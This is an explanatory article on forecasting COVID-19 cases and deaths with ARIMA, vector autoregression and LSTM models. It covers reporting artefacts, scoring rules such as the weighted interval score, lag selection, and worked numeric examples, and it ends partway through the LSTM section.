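# Forecasting epidemic cases and deaths with vector autoregression and LSTM networks: accuracy and failure modes

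## What are case and death series, and how is a forecast of them scored?

Epidemic forecasting is the prediction of how many infections, hospital admissions or deaths a disease will cause over the coming days, weeks or months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities published new counts almost every day, and universities, companies and private individuals published predictions of the next ones. Many of these forecasters used models that learn only from past counts, and three such models recur throughout the literature of 2020 to 2023. The autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) model is a linear formula that predicts a series from its own recent values and recent errors. Vector autoregression (VAR) is a linear model that predicts each of several series, such as cases and deaths, from the past values of all of them. The long short-term memory (LSTM) network is a neural network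 that processes a sequence one step at a time and retains some information from earlier steps. Judging their forecasts requires knowing what the counts measure and what an error of a given size means.

### What a reported count measures

A reported case is a person whom a health authority has recorded as infected, usually after a positive test. Cases differ from infections in number and timing. Someone who catches the virus on 1 March might feel ill on the 5th, take a test on the 7th and enter the national count on the 9th. If that person dies on the 27th, the death may not be reported until April. People who are never tested usually go uncounted, so the count depends on testing as well as on the number of infections. If an authority detects one infection in four in April and one in two in June, reported cases double even if the number of infections stays the same.

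Under-reporting of cases was severe at the start of the pandemic. According to *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made deaths its main forecasting target because death counts were more reliable then. But deaths follow infections by weeks, so they are a late signal.

Daily counts also follow the working week. Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*, divided each day's count by the average of the seven days centred on it, using data for 200 countries that Johns Hopkins University had compiled up to March 2023. Most countries under-reported on Saturdays and Sundays, while Israel under-reported on Fridays and Saturdays, its weekend. UK deaths grouped by the day they entered the national database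 showed a strong weekly cycle, but the same deaths grouped by the date on the death certificate showed none. In the UK, at least, the cycle in deaths therefore came from how offices processed the records. *Correcting delayed reporting of COVID‐19 using the generalized‐Dirichlet‐multinomial method* (2022) describes weeks in which hospitals announced about twice as many deaths on Wednesday as on Monday, enough to look like a surge. Case counts may have a further weekday effect, because people seek tests more on some days than others.

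Published counts then change as late records arrive, laboratories clear backlogs, and officials correct errors or alter the definition of a case. This process is commonly called backfill (*An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, 2021). Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, compared the case counts that US states first published with the versions on file in April 2022. In 721 of 4,241 weeks, or 17%, at least one day's count had changed, and the changes affected 43 of 51 jurisdictions. When a state removes "probable" COVID-19 deaths from its running total, its new deaths for that week can be negative. This happened 11 times in the US data that Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) used to score forecasts in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*.

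Counting by test date instead of report date removes some of these distortions but adds another. Some results for the last few days have not yet arrived, so the end of the curve seems to fall even while infections rise. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, describe this effect, called right truncation, and two remedies. Analysts can drop the incomplete days and accept older data, or estimate the missing part, which is called nowcasting. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (2025) presents a system that learns from past revisions to predict a range for the final value of a preliminary figure.

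Published forecasts can use incident or cumulative counts, and daily or weekly series. An incident count is the number of new cases or deaths in a day or week, while a cumulative count is the running total since the epidemic began. The Johns Hopkins files held daily running totals, so analysts subtracted earlier totals from later ones to get new cases. Lopez and colleagues, for instance, subtracted each Saturday's total from the next Saturday's. A weekly series has fewer points than a daily one, but the weekday cycle largely disappears because each count covers all seven days. A seven-day moving average also largely removes the cycle from daily data, but if it is centred on the day, it includes counts from three later days that were not available at the time.

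### Waves, growth and turning points

A wave is a rise in incident counts followed by a fall. The following invented one lasts seven weeks.

| Week | New cases | Change on previous week | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | – | 400 |
| 2 | 800 | +100% | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,400 | +75% | 2,600 |
| 4 | 1,800 | +29% | 4,400 |
| 5 | 1,500 | −17% | 5,900 |
| 6 | 900 | −40% | 6,800 |
| 7 | 600 | −33% | 7,400 |

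The third column is the growth rate, the relative change in new cases from one period to the next. Many analysts instead use the logarithm of the ratio of new cases in the two periods, which for week 2 is ln(800/400) = 0.69. The turning point, where new cases change from rising to falling, comes after week 4. The growth rate was already shrinking in weeks 3 and 4, while new cases were still rising. The running total flattens but never falls, so a model can follow it closely and still give little information about the peak.

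The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. R₀ is its value at the start of an epidemic, when nobody is immune, and Rₜ is its value at time t, which reflects immunity, restrictions and changes in behaviour. Infections grow when Rₜ is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. The growth rate also depends on the time between one infection and the next. If everybody passed the virus on exactly five days after catching it, infections would multiply by Rₜ every five days, and a doubling every week would correspond to an Rₜ of about 1.6.

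Lopez and colleagues used Rₜ to divide the US epidemic into phases. They classed a week as increasing when Rₜ had a 90% probability of exceeding 1, and as decreasing when it had a 90% probability of being below 1. Weeks between an increase and a decrease were peaks, and weeks between a decrease and an increase were nadirs. These labels are easier to assign in hindsight than during the epidemic.

### Retrospective tests and real-time forecasts

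The horizon of a forecast is how far ahead it extends, for example 10 days or 4 weeks. To measure accuracy, researchers usually split a series by time. They fit the model to the earlier part, the training data, and compare its predictions with the later part, the test data. In a more demanding design, they move the split forward in steps and make a new forecast at each one, as a working forecaster would.

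In a retrospective test, researchers already have the whole series, usually in its corrected form. A real-time forecaster records the forecast before anyone knows the outcome and has only the data available that day, including its gaps and errors. Forecast errors therefore tend to be smaller in retrospective tests.

A simulated real-time test lies in between, and depends on archives that keep every past version of the counts. For a forecast dated 28 September 2020, *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (2021) trained its models only on vintage data, meaning the numbers available that day. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* (2023) instead used a finalised data set, downloaded in July 2022, to compare models under ideal conditions. Both designs are legitimate, but their error figures are not comparable.

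A forecast's error is also compared with that of a baseline, usually one that carries the last observed value forward. After week 4 of the invented wave, this baseline predicts 1,800 cases for each of weeks 5, 6 and 7. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up with the CDC in April 2020 to collect forecasts from many teams, used a baseline of this kind. According to Cramer and colleagues, its central prediction was the latest weekly count, and the uncertainty around it was based on past week-to-week changes. A model that cannot beat this baseline is no more accurate than repeating the last published number.

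### Scoring a single number

Three measures dominate the literature. With yᵢ for the outcome, ŷᵢ for the forecast and n for the number of forecasts, they are:

MAE (mean absolute error) = (1/n) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

RMSE (root mean squared error) = √[ (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ]

MAPE (mean absolute percentage error) = (100/n) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / yᵢ

The baseline's three forecasts above miss by 300, 900 and 1,200 cases. Its MAE is 800 and its RMSE is 883, which is higher because squaring gives the largest miss more weight. Its MAPE is 107%, since the misses are 20%, 100% and 200% of the actual counts. If the same forecasts were added up into running totals, the MAPE would be only 18%.

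MAE and RMSE are in cases or deaths, so they grow with the size of the place and of the wave. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, advise caution about using MAPE, a percentage error, to compare countries instead. Forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, but the percentage error is 50% both times. MAPE is also undefined when the outcome is zero, which is common in daily counts for small places.

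### Scoring a range

A hospital can't tell from a single number how bad next month could plausibly get, so many forecasters publish prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. If 80% intervals contain only half of the outcomes, the forecaster was overconfident. Coverage cannot rank models by itself, because an interval from zero to the whole population always contains the outcome but is useless.

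The interval score deals with this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, and an outcome y, it is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (amount by which y falls below l) + (2/α) × (amount by which y exceeds u)

and lower is better. Take an 80% interval of 800 to 1,300 cases, so that α = 0.2, and suppose that 1,500 cases occur. The width is 500 and the outcome lies 200 above the upper end, so the score is 500 + (2/0.2) × 200 = 2,500. A more cautious interval of 600 to 1,600 would have scored 1,000. Had 1,000 cases occurred, the narrow interval would have won, by 500 to 1,000.

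The factor 2/α gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe, a property statisticians call propriety. For an 80% interval, the factor is 10. Raising the upper end by one case always adds one point to the score, but removes ten points of penalty if the outcome lies beyond it. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a one in ten chance of exceeding the upper end, which is where the upper end of an 80% interval belongs.

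The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median forecast m. Bracher and colleagues define the version in general use, for K intervals, as

WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ ] / (K + ½)

With the single interval above and a median of 1,000, this gives (250 + 250) / 1.5, or about 333. A forecast of exactly 1,000 cases with no uncertainty would have scored 500, the plain absolute error. The WIS is an absolute error adjusted to reward well-judged uncertainty, and it is still measured in cases or deaths. It is the sum of penalties for the width of the intervals, for outcomes above them (underprediction) and for outcomes below them (overprediction). The Forecast Hub asked teams for a median and 11 intervals for deaths, and a median and three intervals for cases.

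Since the WIS grows with the counts, a score of 300 may be good for Texas in January but bad for Vermont in June. A team can also lower its average by skipping difficult weeks. Relative WIS corrects for both problems. For each pair of models, the evaluators divide one model's mean WIS by the other's, using only the forecasts that both made. They take the geometric mean of each model's ratios against all the others and divide it by the baseline's geometric mean, so the baseline always scores 1. In the evaluation by Cramer and colleagues, the Forecast Hub's ensemble, which from July 2020 was the median of the submitted forecasts, scored 0.61 for US deaths between April 2020 and October 2021, or about 39% less error than the baseline.

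### Why forecasters turned to time-series models in 2020

ARIMA, VAR and LSTM models were natural choices in 2020. Daily counts for almost every country were free to download, standard software could fit all three models, and none of them required knowledge of the new virus. Epidemic counts also suit models that predict from past values, because today's infections cause next week's and nearby values are therefore similar. Since reported cases rise before deaths, a VAR model could use cases to help predict deaths. An LSTM network could in principle also learn nonlinear relationships.

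The main alternative was a compartmental model, which starts from how a disease spreads. The common SEIR version divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), exposed but not yet infectious (E), infectious (I) and removed through recovery or death (R). Each day about β × S × I / N people move from susceptible to exposed, and fixed fractions of the exposed and infectious groups move on to the next stage. If people leave the infectious group at a rate γ, the reproduction number is (β/γ) × (S/N). It falls as the susceptible group shrinks, so the model produces a peak even if nobody changes their behaviour. But the model depends on assumptions about how the disease spreads. The basic version treats everyone as equally likely to meet everyone else, and Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a small error in an estimated parameter can lead to a very different forecast. ARIMA, VAR and LSTM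 models avoid those assumptions, but when they have only counts to learn from, they have no term for the number of people still susceptible and can only predict the end of a wave from patterns in the counts.

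## How do ARIMA and vector autoregressive models forecast an epidemic?

ARIMA and VAR models both extend autoregression, which predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of its most recent values, with weights estimated from past data.

### From an autoregression to ARIMA

The lag order p is the number of past time steps that the model uses. An autoregression of order p is

y(t) = c + φ₁ y(t−1) + φ₂ y(t−2) + … + φₚ y(t−p) + e(t)

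where y(t) is the value on day or week t, c is a constant, and each φ is a coefficient. The last term, e(t), is the error, the part of y(t) that past values do not explain. The model treats the errors as white noise, meaning that they average zero, keep the same spread and are uncorrelated from one step to the next. With one lag, c = 0 and φ₁ = 1.2, a count of 500 cases this week gives forecasts of 600 for next week and 720 for the week after. With φ₁ = 0.8 the forecasts are 400 and 320.

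The very small autoregression in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* predicts a region's future case rate from the current rate and the rates 7 and 14 days earlier, each averaged over seven days. Its forecasts were competitive in accuracy with many leading case forecasts in the US Forecast Hub.

ARIMA adds differencing and moving-average terms. Differencing replaces a series by its step-to-step changes. If w(t) is the series after d rounds of differencing, the ARIMA(p,d,q) model is

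w(t) = c + φ₁ w(t−1) + … + φₚ w(t−p) + θ₁ e(t−1) + … + θ_q e(t−q) + e(t)

The θ coefficients determine how much of a recent forecast error carries over into the next forecast. Suppose a model has one round of differencing, no autoregressive terms and θ₁ = −0.5. If the forecast was 1,000 cases and 1,100 were reported, the next forecast is 1,100 − 0.5 × 100 = 1,050. It keeps only half of the 100-case error, which is sensible when a laboratory backlog may have inflated the count.

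Many familiar forecasts are special cases of the ARIMA equation. Nau's *Slides on ARIMA models* lists ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant as the random walk, whose forecast repeats the last observed value. The baseline makes the same forecast, so any ARIMA model that beats it has outperformed one of the simplest ARIMA models.

### Adding deaths: the vector autoregression

An ARIMA model of deaths uses only past deaths. A VAR model has one equation per series, and each equation contains the past values of every series. Economists have used it since Christopher Sims introduced it to macroeconomics in 1980. With cases C, deaths D and one lag, the equations are

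C(t) = c₁ + a₁₁ C(t−1) + a₁₂ D(t−1) + e₁(t)

D(t) = c₂ + a₂₁ C(t−1) + a₂₂ D(t−1) + e₂(t)

The coefficients a₁₁ and a₂₂ link each series to its own past. The coefficient a₁₂ links past deaths to future cases. It has no biological meaning, although it could be negative if people become more careful after deaths rise. The coefficient a₂₁ links past cases to future deaths and matters most for forecasting. If it is well above zero, a rise in cases raises the forecast of deaths before deaths have risen. Statisticians say that cases "Granger-cause" deaths when past cases improve the prediction of deaths beyond what past deaths already offer, which does not by itself show that cases cause deaths.

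For k series and p lags, the general form is

Y(t) = c + A₁ Y(t−1) + A₂ Y(t−2) + … + Aₚ Y(t−p) + e(t)

where Y(t) is the list of all k values at time t and each A is a k × k table of coefficients. Gomez-Cravioto, Diaz-Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Data Analysis and Forecasting of the COVID-19 Spread*, used this form for daily cases and deaths in Mexico. More lags matter for deaths because people die weeks after infection. In a daily model with 29 lags, the deaths equation has 29 separate coefficients on past cases, and the largest should be those near the usual delay between a case report and a death report.

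Hierro, Garzón and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting mortality for Covid-19 in the US using the delayed elasticity method*, estimated the link between past cases and later deaths without a full VAR. They regressed the logarithm of total US deaths on the logarithm of total cases some days earlier, using 26 days of data from March 2020. They tried delays of one to ten days and chose nine because it gave the smallest error on the next three days. The coefficient was 0.78, so 1% more cases predicted 0.78% more deaths nine days later. It was 0.90 for California, and 0.76 for New York City with a delay of seven days.

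These numbers are uncertain and can change over time. While cases grow at a steady rate, the total nine days ago is a fixed fraction of today's total, so almost any delay fits the data equally well with a different coefficient. The coefficient also changes with testing, which affects recorded cases more than deaths. Hierro and colleagues write that it can also change because of new treatments, changes in how authorities count deaths, and shifts in the ages of those infected, and they recommend re-estimating the equation often.

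A VAR model predicts each of its series from the past values of all of them, which can produce odd equations. *A Vector Autoregression Prediction Model for COVID-19 Outbreak* (2021) combined US cases, deaths and recoveries with the temperature and humidity in Washington, D.C., so one of its equations predicts Washington's temperature partly from past COVID-19 deaths. The usual alternative is to treat weather as exogenous, meaning it helps predict cases and deaths but has no equation of its own.

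### Logarithms, differences and stationarity

Fixed coefficients suit a stationary series, one whose mean, variance and autocorrelations stay constant over time. Epidemic counts are rarely stationary, since cases may rise from 200 a day to 20,000 and fall back within a few months. Forecasters therefore usually take logarithms of the counts and then difference them.

Logarithms turn steady percentage growth into a straight line. Counts of 400, 600, 900 and 1,350 rise by 200, 300 and 450, but their natural logarithms rise by 0.41 each time. Logarithms also even out noise that grows with the counts. A 20% weekend dip is 40 cases in a quiet month and 4,000 in a wave, but it lowers the logarithm by the same amount.

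Using logarithms also keeps forecasts from being negative once they are converted back. Khan and Lounis (2021), in *Short-term forecasting of daily infections, fatalities and recoveries about COVID-19 in Algeria*, fitted a VAR model to counts instead. Their lowest forecast was 63 new infections in a day, with a 95% interval from −89 to 214.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, and many places had days without a death. Forecasters commonly add one to every count, as Hierro and colleagues did for New York City. This distorts small numbers, because a rise from 0 deaths to 1 then looks as large as a rise from 1 to 3. Adding one doesn't help where a data correction has made a count negative.

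Since differences of logarithms are growth rates, an ARIMA(p,1,q) model of log counts describes how the growth rate changes, and its long-run forecast depends mainly on d and c. R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* sets out the cases, which are easy to translate into epidemic terms:

| Rounds of differencing (d) | Constant (c) | Long-run forecast of the logarithm | Meaning for case counts |
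|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zero | a constant | cases level off |
| 1 | not zero | a line with the average past slope | cases grow or shrink at the average past rate |
| 2 | zero | a line set by the last few observations | cases keep growing or shrinking at about the latest rate |
| 2 | not zero | a quadratic curve | growth speeds up or slows down without end |

In the long run, only the forecast in the last row can peak. It does so when c is negative, because the growth rate then falls by the same amount every week. A forecaster who picks d = 2 during a surge is in effect assuming exponential growth for the whole forecast.

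Analysts use unit-root tests to decide how many times to difference a series. A series has a unit root when shocks to it never fade, as in a random walk, where a jump of 100 cases raises every later forecast by 100. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test regresses each change in the series on the previous level and on earlier changes. If a high level tends to precede a fall, the series is pulled back towards a mean and the test rejects the unit root. The KPSS test starts from the opposite assumption, that the series is stationary around a trend, so a small p-value is evidence of a unit root, as statsmodels' *Stationarity and detrending (ADF/KPSS)* explains. Analysts often run both tests, because failing to reject an assumption does not show that it is true.

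Neither test checks whether the same coefficients hold in every wave. *Mathematical Modeling of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths and the Impact of Vaccinations*, a study of Peru, covered several waves, and its ADF tests rejected a unit root in daily cases, deaths and vaccinations, with p-values below 0.01. Counts that rise and then return to low levels can pass such a test even when one wave behaves quite differently from the next.

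Differencing also discards information. Log cases and log deaths may each wander while the gap between them, which reflects the share of cases that end in death, stays fairly stable. For such series, called cointegrated, OTexts' *Vector autoregressions* recommends a vector error correction model, which adds a term that pulls the series back towards their usual relation. For COVID-19, testing, vaccination and new variants changed this relation, so the term could pull forecasts in the wrong direction.

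### Choosing the number of lags

Too few lags leave out useful information, and too many add noise. The usual way to choose is to fit the model at every lag order up to some maximum and take the order with the lowest information criterion, a measure of misfit plus a penalty for each coefficient. Hellstern and Shojaie (2025), in *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion*, give the two most common criteria for a VAR as

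AIC(p) = ln|Σ(p)| + (2/n) × k²p

BIC(p) = ln|Σ(p)| + (ln n/n) × k²p

where n is the number of observations and |Σ(p)| is the determinant of the error covariance matrix, a single number that summarises the size of the one-step errors. AIC stands for the Akaike information criterion and BIC for the Bayesian one. Take two series and 350 days of data. One more lag adds four coefficients, so the logarithm of the determinant must fall by at least 0.023 to justify the extra lag under AIC and by 0.067 under BIC. BIC therefore gives shorter models. In an example from OTexts on US consumption and income, a corrected version of AIC gave five lags and BIC gave one.

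Published COVID-19 models differ widely in lag order. *A Vector Autoregression Prediction Model for COVID-19 Outbreak* uses 8 daily lags and Khan and Lounis use 18, both chosen after consulting several criteria. In *All Models Are Useful*, Adiga, Wang and colleagues (2021) produced weekly forecasts for US counties. Every week, they used BIC to select an ARIMA model for each county from the latest ten weeks of data, searching over p and q from 0 to 3 and d from 0 to 2.

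AIC and BIC can lead to far too many lags on epidemic data. Hellstern and Shojaie modelled daily cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York City from February 2020 to July 2024. They differenced the series once, after which both the ADF and KPSS tests indicated stationarity. Allowing a maximum of 30 lags, they got 30 with AIC, 24 with BIC and 8 with their own criterion, which uses a plain sum of squared errors and estimates the penalty from the data. In one-day-ahead forecasts over the last fifth of the period, the weighted squared error was 1.33 with 30 lags, 1.30 with 24 and 1.04 with 8.

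On that scale, always predicting the test period's average daily change would score about 1, so even the best of these models had little skill at forecasting the next day's change. The series were differenced without first taking logarithms. Least squares gives most weight to large changes, and those during the Omicron wave of early 2022 were probably far larger than those of 2024.

A simulation in the same paper suggests why the standard criteria perform poorly. Hellstern and Shojaie generated three series from a VAR with two lags, but shifted the mean back and forth every tenth of the sample. AIC and BIC did worse as the sample grew, and with 5,000 observations neither found the correct lag order in any of 250 simulated data sets. An epidemic with lockdowns and new variants also shifts from one regime to another, so a low AIC for such a series is weak evidence that the lag order is right.

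### Counting and estimating the coefficients

Least squares estimates the coefficients of a VAR one equation at a time, minimising the sum of squared errors over the training data. Moving-average terms need a different method, usually maximum likelihood, because past errors can't be observed directly. A VAR with k series and p lags has k equations, each with a constant and one coefficient for every series at every lag. That gives kp + 1 parameters per equation and k(kp + 1) in total.

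| Series (k) | Lags (p) | Coefficients per equation | Coefficients in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 55 | 165 |
| 5 | 8 | 41 | 205 |
| 2 | 29 | 59 | 118 |
| 50 | 7 | 351 | 17,550 |

The 165 belong to the Algerian model and the 205 to the American one with the weather series. The last row is for a hypothetical model of cases in fifty states with a week of lags.

A year of daily counts gives 364 daily changes. With two series and 29 lags, 335 of them have a full set of past values, so each equation has about six observations per coefficient. With fifty series and seven lags, each equation has 351 coefficients and only 357 usable days. It can fit its training data almost exactly, including the noise, and its forecasts will be useless. As a rough guide from regression theory, estimating m coefficients from n well-behaved observations raises the expected squared error of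 a one-step forecast by a fraction of about m/(n − m). The increase is about 21% for the two-series model and more than 50-fold for the fifty-series model.

Neighbouring lags make the coefficients harder to estimate because case counts from six and seven days ago are nearly equal. Least squares may estimate the sum of their two coefficients well but each one poorly, for example returning +0.9 for one and −0.7 for the other. The forecast is reasonable while the two counts stay close but goes wrong when they diverge, for instance at the start of a surge.

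Long runs of zeros can make estimation fail. If a region had no cases during the training period, its past values are a column of zeros and least squares has no unique solution. Panja, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCastBench*, tested 15 forecasting models on 40 epidemic data sets and left VAR out for this reason. In their COVID-19 data for Chinese provinces, 75% of the daily values were zero. Their tuberculosis data covered 31 provinces for 60 months, so a VAR with two lags would need 63 coefficients per equation, more than the number of months.

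A sparse VAR sets many coefficients to exactly zero. One way to do this is to minimize the sum of squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so a predictor stays only if it reduces the error enough to offset its penalty. *High Dimensional Forecasting via Interpretable Vector Autoregression* (2014) uses a penalty that drops long lags first, so estimating the coefficients also selects the lags. Adiga and colleagues used an older technique, stepwise regression, which adds and removes predictors one at a time. Their county forecasts could draw on past cases in any county in the state. For a state with fifty counties and seven lags, each equation has 350 candidate predictors, and the procedure kept a small set of them.

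Bayesian shrinkage keeps all the coefficients but pulls them towards values chosen in advance. A common choice for VAR models is the Minnesota prior, which pulls the system towards either a constant or a random walk. In the random-walk version, each series starts with a coefficient of 1 on its own last value and 0 on everything else, and the estimates move away from these values only as far as the data support. With very little data, the forecast therefore stays close to the baseline. However, in simulations in *VARX-L* (2015) where only a few coefficients at two of the lags were nonzero, a Bayesian VAR did very poorly because it could not remove the irrelevant lags and variables. The sparse methods did much better.

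Forecasters can also share coefficients between places. The three-lag autoregression described earlier has four coefficients for each quantile and horizon, and it uses the same four for all 306 US hospital regions. A 21-day training window therefore gives 306 × 21 = 6,426 observations. The short window lets the model adapt when the epidemic changes, and pooling the regions makes up for having fewer days of data. The drawback is that New York and rural Montana get the same coefficients.

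### Forecasting more than one step ahead

A fitted one-step model forecasts more than one week ahead by predicting next week, treating that prediction as an observation, predicting the week after, and so on. In a VAR, the forecast deaths for week 3 depend on the forecast cases for week 2, so an error in one series spreads to the other.

The alternative is a direct forecast, with a separate regression for each horizon. For a horizon of h steps and a single series,

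y(t+h) = b₀ + b₁ y(t) + b₂ y(t−1) + … + error

with different coefficients for every h. Adiga and colleagues fitted four such equations, for one to four weeks ahead, so that a large error at week 1 would not carry over into week 2. They acknowledged the drawback that an accurate forecast for week 1 is not used either. The separate equations can also produce a jagged path, since nothing ties week 3 to week 2.

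Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) explain in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series* that iterated forecasts use the data more efficiently if the one-step model is correct, while direct forecasts suffer less if it is wrong. On 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002, iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, and their advantage grew with the horizon. According to *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, neither approach is best in general, because the result depends on the sample size, the horizon and how the forecaster picks the lags.

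The direct approach may suit epidemics better, since a linear one-step model of an outbreak is almost certainly wrong. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) found that almost all of the top-ranked models for forecasting influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead were direct. Most of those were neural networks, so the result may not apply to VAR models.

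### A worked example with cases and deaths

Let g(t) be the weekly change in the logarithm of new cases, and m(t) the weekly change in the logarithm of new deaths. Suppose that a VAR with one lag, fitted to these changes, gave

g(t) = 0.8 g(t−1)

m(t) = 0.6 g(t−1) + 0.2 m(t−1)

The coefficients are invented, and for simplicity the constants and the effect of deaths on cases are zero. With the coefficient of 0.6, each 0.10 of growth in log cases last week adds 0.06 to the forecast growth in log deaths this week. If case growth stayed constant, death growth would settle at 0.6/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75 times that rate, which happens to be close to the 0.78 that Hierro and colleagues estimated.

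Suppose that this week brought 10,000 cases and 100 deaths, with g = 0.40 and m = 0.30. Cases have grown by 49% in a week, since e^0.40 = 1.49. Iteration gives:

| Weeks ahead | g | m | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 13,800 | 135 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 17,800 | 174 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 21,800 | 213 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 25,700 | 251 |

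Cases multiply by about 2.6 in four weeks. Each week's growth is 80% of the previous week's, so it shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, and the forecast has no peak however large the wave. If the forecast ran indefinitely, cases would level off at about 49,500 a week.

A small error in the main coefficient changes the forecast substantially. With 0.9 in place of 0.8, cases would multiply by 3.4 in four weeks. Even with the right coefficients, the weekly errors accumulate. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 80% interval for cases runs from about 11,400 to 16,700 one week ahead and from about 11,000 to 59,000 four weeks ahead. The model allows for a fall in cases, but only through negative random errors.

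Suppose instead that cases have begun to fall while deaths are still rising, so g = −0.20 and m = 0.30. The next change in log deaths is 0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.30 = −0.06.

| Weeks ahead | g | m | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 | −0.16 | −0.06 | 8,500 | 94 |
| 2 | −0.13 | −0.11 | 7,500 | 85 |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 6,800 | 77 |
| 4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 6,200 | 71 |

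The VAR forecasts an immediate fall in deaths, after a week in which they rose by 35%. An autoregression on deaths alone, such as m(t) = 0.8 m(t−1), would have predicted another rise, to 127. The main advantage of a VAR over an ARIMA model in an epidemic is that it can predict a downturn in deaths before it starts, provided cases have already turned down. With one weekly lag, the predicted downturn comes too early if people typically die two or three weeks after their test. A model with more lags could place it later.

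Longer lags alone can also make forecast cases peak and then fall. Suppose that g(t) = 1.2 g(t−1) − 0.5 g(t−2) and that g was 0.40 in each of the last two weeks. The next four values are 0.28, 0.14, 0.02 and −0.04, so the model predicts a peak in the third week. The forecast turns down because the coefficient on the second lag is negative. Together the two coefficients imply a cycle of about 11 weeks, whatever the height of the wave. If cases had grown twice as fast, with g at 0.80 in both weeks, the forecast peak would still fall in the third week, whereas in an SEIR model a faster wave uses up susceptible people sooner and peaks earlier. The coefficients are estimated from the waves in the training data, and a new variant or a lockdown can make the next wave longer or shorter.

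## How does a long short-term memory network forecast an epidemic?

An LSTM network is a formula with thousands of adjustable weights that turns a sequence of past values into a forecast. The effect of an extra 100 cases yesterday depends on the other recent values, so the same rise can lead to different forecasts early and late in a wave. In a linear model, those 100 cases would always change the forecast by the same amount.

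### Cutting the series into windows

Training requires examples with known answers, so forecasters cut the series into windows of past values, each paired with the value or values that followed. Suppose daily cases over eight days were 100, 120, 150, 170, 160, 190, 220 and 250. With a five-day window and a target one day ahead, the first example has the inputs 100, 120, 150, 170 and 160 and the target 190. Moving the window forward one day gives a second example with the target 220, and moving it again gives a third with the target 250. A series of n days gives n − w − m + 1 examples, where w is the window length and m is the number of days in the target. A year of daily counts with a 28-day window and a one-day target gives 337 examples.

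Published window lengths vary a lot. Sheikhi and Kowsari (2023) used five days in *Time series forecasting of COVID-19 infections and deaths*, and Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues used 28. Sembiring, Wahyuni and Sediyono (2024) chose 21 days in *LSTM algorithm optimization for COVID-19 prediction model* because the virus can take two weeks to cause symptoms. Forecasting deaths requires a long window for the same reason that it requires many lags in a VAR, but a longer window leaves fewer training examples.

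### One step through an LSTM unit

The network processes a window one day at a time. Each of its units carries two numbers from one day to the next: the cell state c, which serves as its memory, and the hidden state h, which is its output. Both start at zero. With x(t) for the input on day t, the standard equations are

f(t) = σ(W₁ [h(t−1), x(t)] + b₁)

i(t) = σ(W₂ [h(t−1), x(t)] + b₂)

g(t) = tanh(W₃ [h(t−1), x(t)] + b₃)

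c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

o(t) = σ(W₄ [h(t−1), x(t)] + b₄)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

Each W is a set of weights and each b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The forget gate f sets the share of the old cell state that is kept. The input gate i sets how much of the new candidate value g enters the cell state, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state.

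This example uses a single LSTM unit with invented weights. Daily cases are divided by 10,000, so today's count of 5,000 becomes the input x = 0.5. Yesterday's step produced a hidden state h = 0.2 and a cell state c = 0.6.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | σ(1.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 1.0) | 0.83 |
| Input gate | σ(2.0 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 − 0.7) | 0.62 |
| Candidate | tanh(1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) | 0.69 |
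| Cell state | 0.83 × 0.6 + 0.62 × 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Output gate | σ(1.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) | 0.65 |
| Hidden state | 0.65 × tanh(0.93) | 0.47 |

After the last day of the window, an output layer computes the forecast as a weighted sum of all the units' hidden states. If this unit is the only one and its output weight is 1.2, the forecast is 1.2 × 0.47 = 0.57, or about 5,660 cases before rounding.

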